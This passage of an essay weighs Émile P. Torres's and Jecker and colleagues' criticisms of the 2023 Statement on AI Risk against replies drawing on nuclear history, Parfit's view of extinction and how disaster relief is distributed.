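In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Torres responded that extinction "would directly affect the elite, which is why they care", according to HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023). Lesser dangers to marginalised people did not attract such signatures. Torres accepted that extinction would kill marginalised groups along with everyone else, but argued that they would also lose if money went to preventing hypothetical disasters while their present problems were ignored.

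The history of nuclear testing gives this argument some support, since alarm among the nuclear powers' own citizens did more to end atmospheric tests than the Marshallese petition had. But the 1963 treaty also reduced fallout in countries that did not negotiate it. Elites who act to save themselves can protect other people too, if nobody can escape the danger alone.

Torres has also made an argument that seems to conflict with this one. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) says that many influential people in AI would not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, as long as suitable digital or biologically enhanced successors replaced it. In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) again accuses technology leaders of indifference to humanity. The two arguments are compatible if these people want to survive personally, perhaps as digital minds,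 and do not care what happens to the species. Torres notes that Altman joined a waiting list to have his brain preserved. Still, this is evidence about a few individuals, and the statement's hundreds of signatories could have had many motives.

By 2025 Torres agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about who would die. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres writes that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but that nobody is close to building one. Torres wants a permanent ban, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence once it knows how to do so safely.

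Jecker and colleagues, who study medical ethics, object more to the effect of the debate than to the signatories' motives. They argue that dramatic talk of extinction diverts attention from how to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. AI companies have a financial conflict of interest when they lead that debate, and their leaders are mostly in rich Western countries. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found none from Africa or South America. Jecker and colleagues also cite the philosopher William MacAskill's admission that longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations, favours moving some resources away from the global poor. They want people to take the risk of extinction seriously alongside other harms.

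Their evidence is stronger on who influences the debate than on whether anyone has lost attention or money. They cite a 2023 poll in which most of 1,600 scientists named immediate problems such as bias and fraud, so talk of extinction had evidently not made scientists forget them. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. These problems may still have lost some attention, since nobody knows how much they would otherwise have received.

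Part of the dispute is about why extinction would be bad, a moral question that past death rates cannot settle. Torres regards extinction as the worst catastrophe because it would kill the most people, and sees only a difference of degree between the deaths of 99% and 100% of humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought losing the last 1% would be far worse than losing the first 99%, because it would also prevent all future generations. People who agree with Parfit will tend to spend more on preventing extinction and less on making smaller disasters fairer.

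The simplest reply to Torres and Jecker is that a disaster that killed everyone would kill the poor too. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average. More than 6 million of those lives would be in developing countries, where most people live. But nobody can measure whether a policy has lowered the risk by that much, whereas researchers can count the lives that mosquito nets save.

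Another reply is that if smaller catastrophes hurt the poor most, concern for the poor is a reason to prevent those catastrophes too. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons, which would reduce the risk of both extinction and smaller disasters. But the record of 1943 and 2021 is strong evidence that when prevention fails, the distribution of food and vaccines affects who dies. Someone who thinks only about extinction has little reason to plan that distribution, because extinction would leave nobody to supply. Jecker and colleagues are right to insist on fair distribution for any disaster that leaves survivors.
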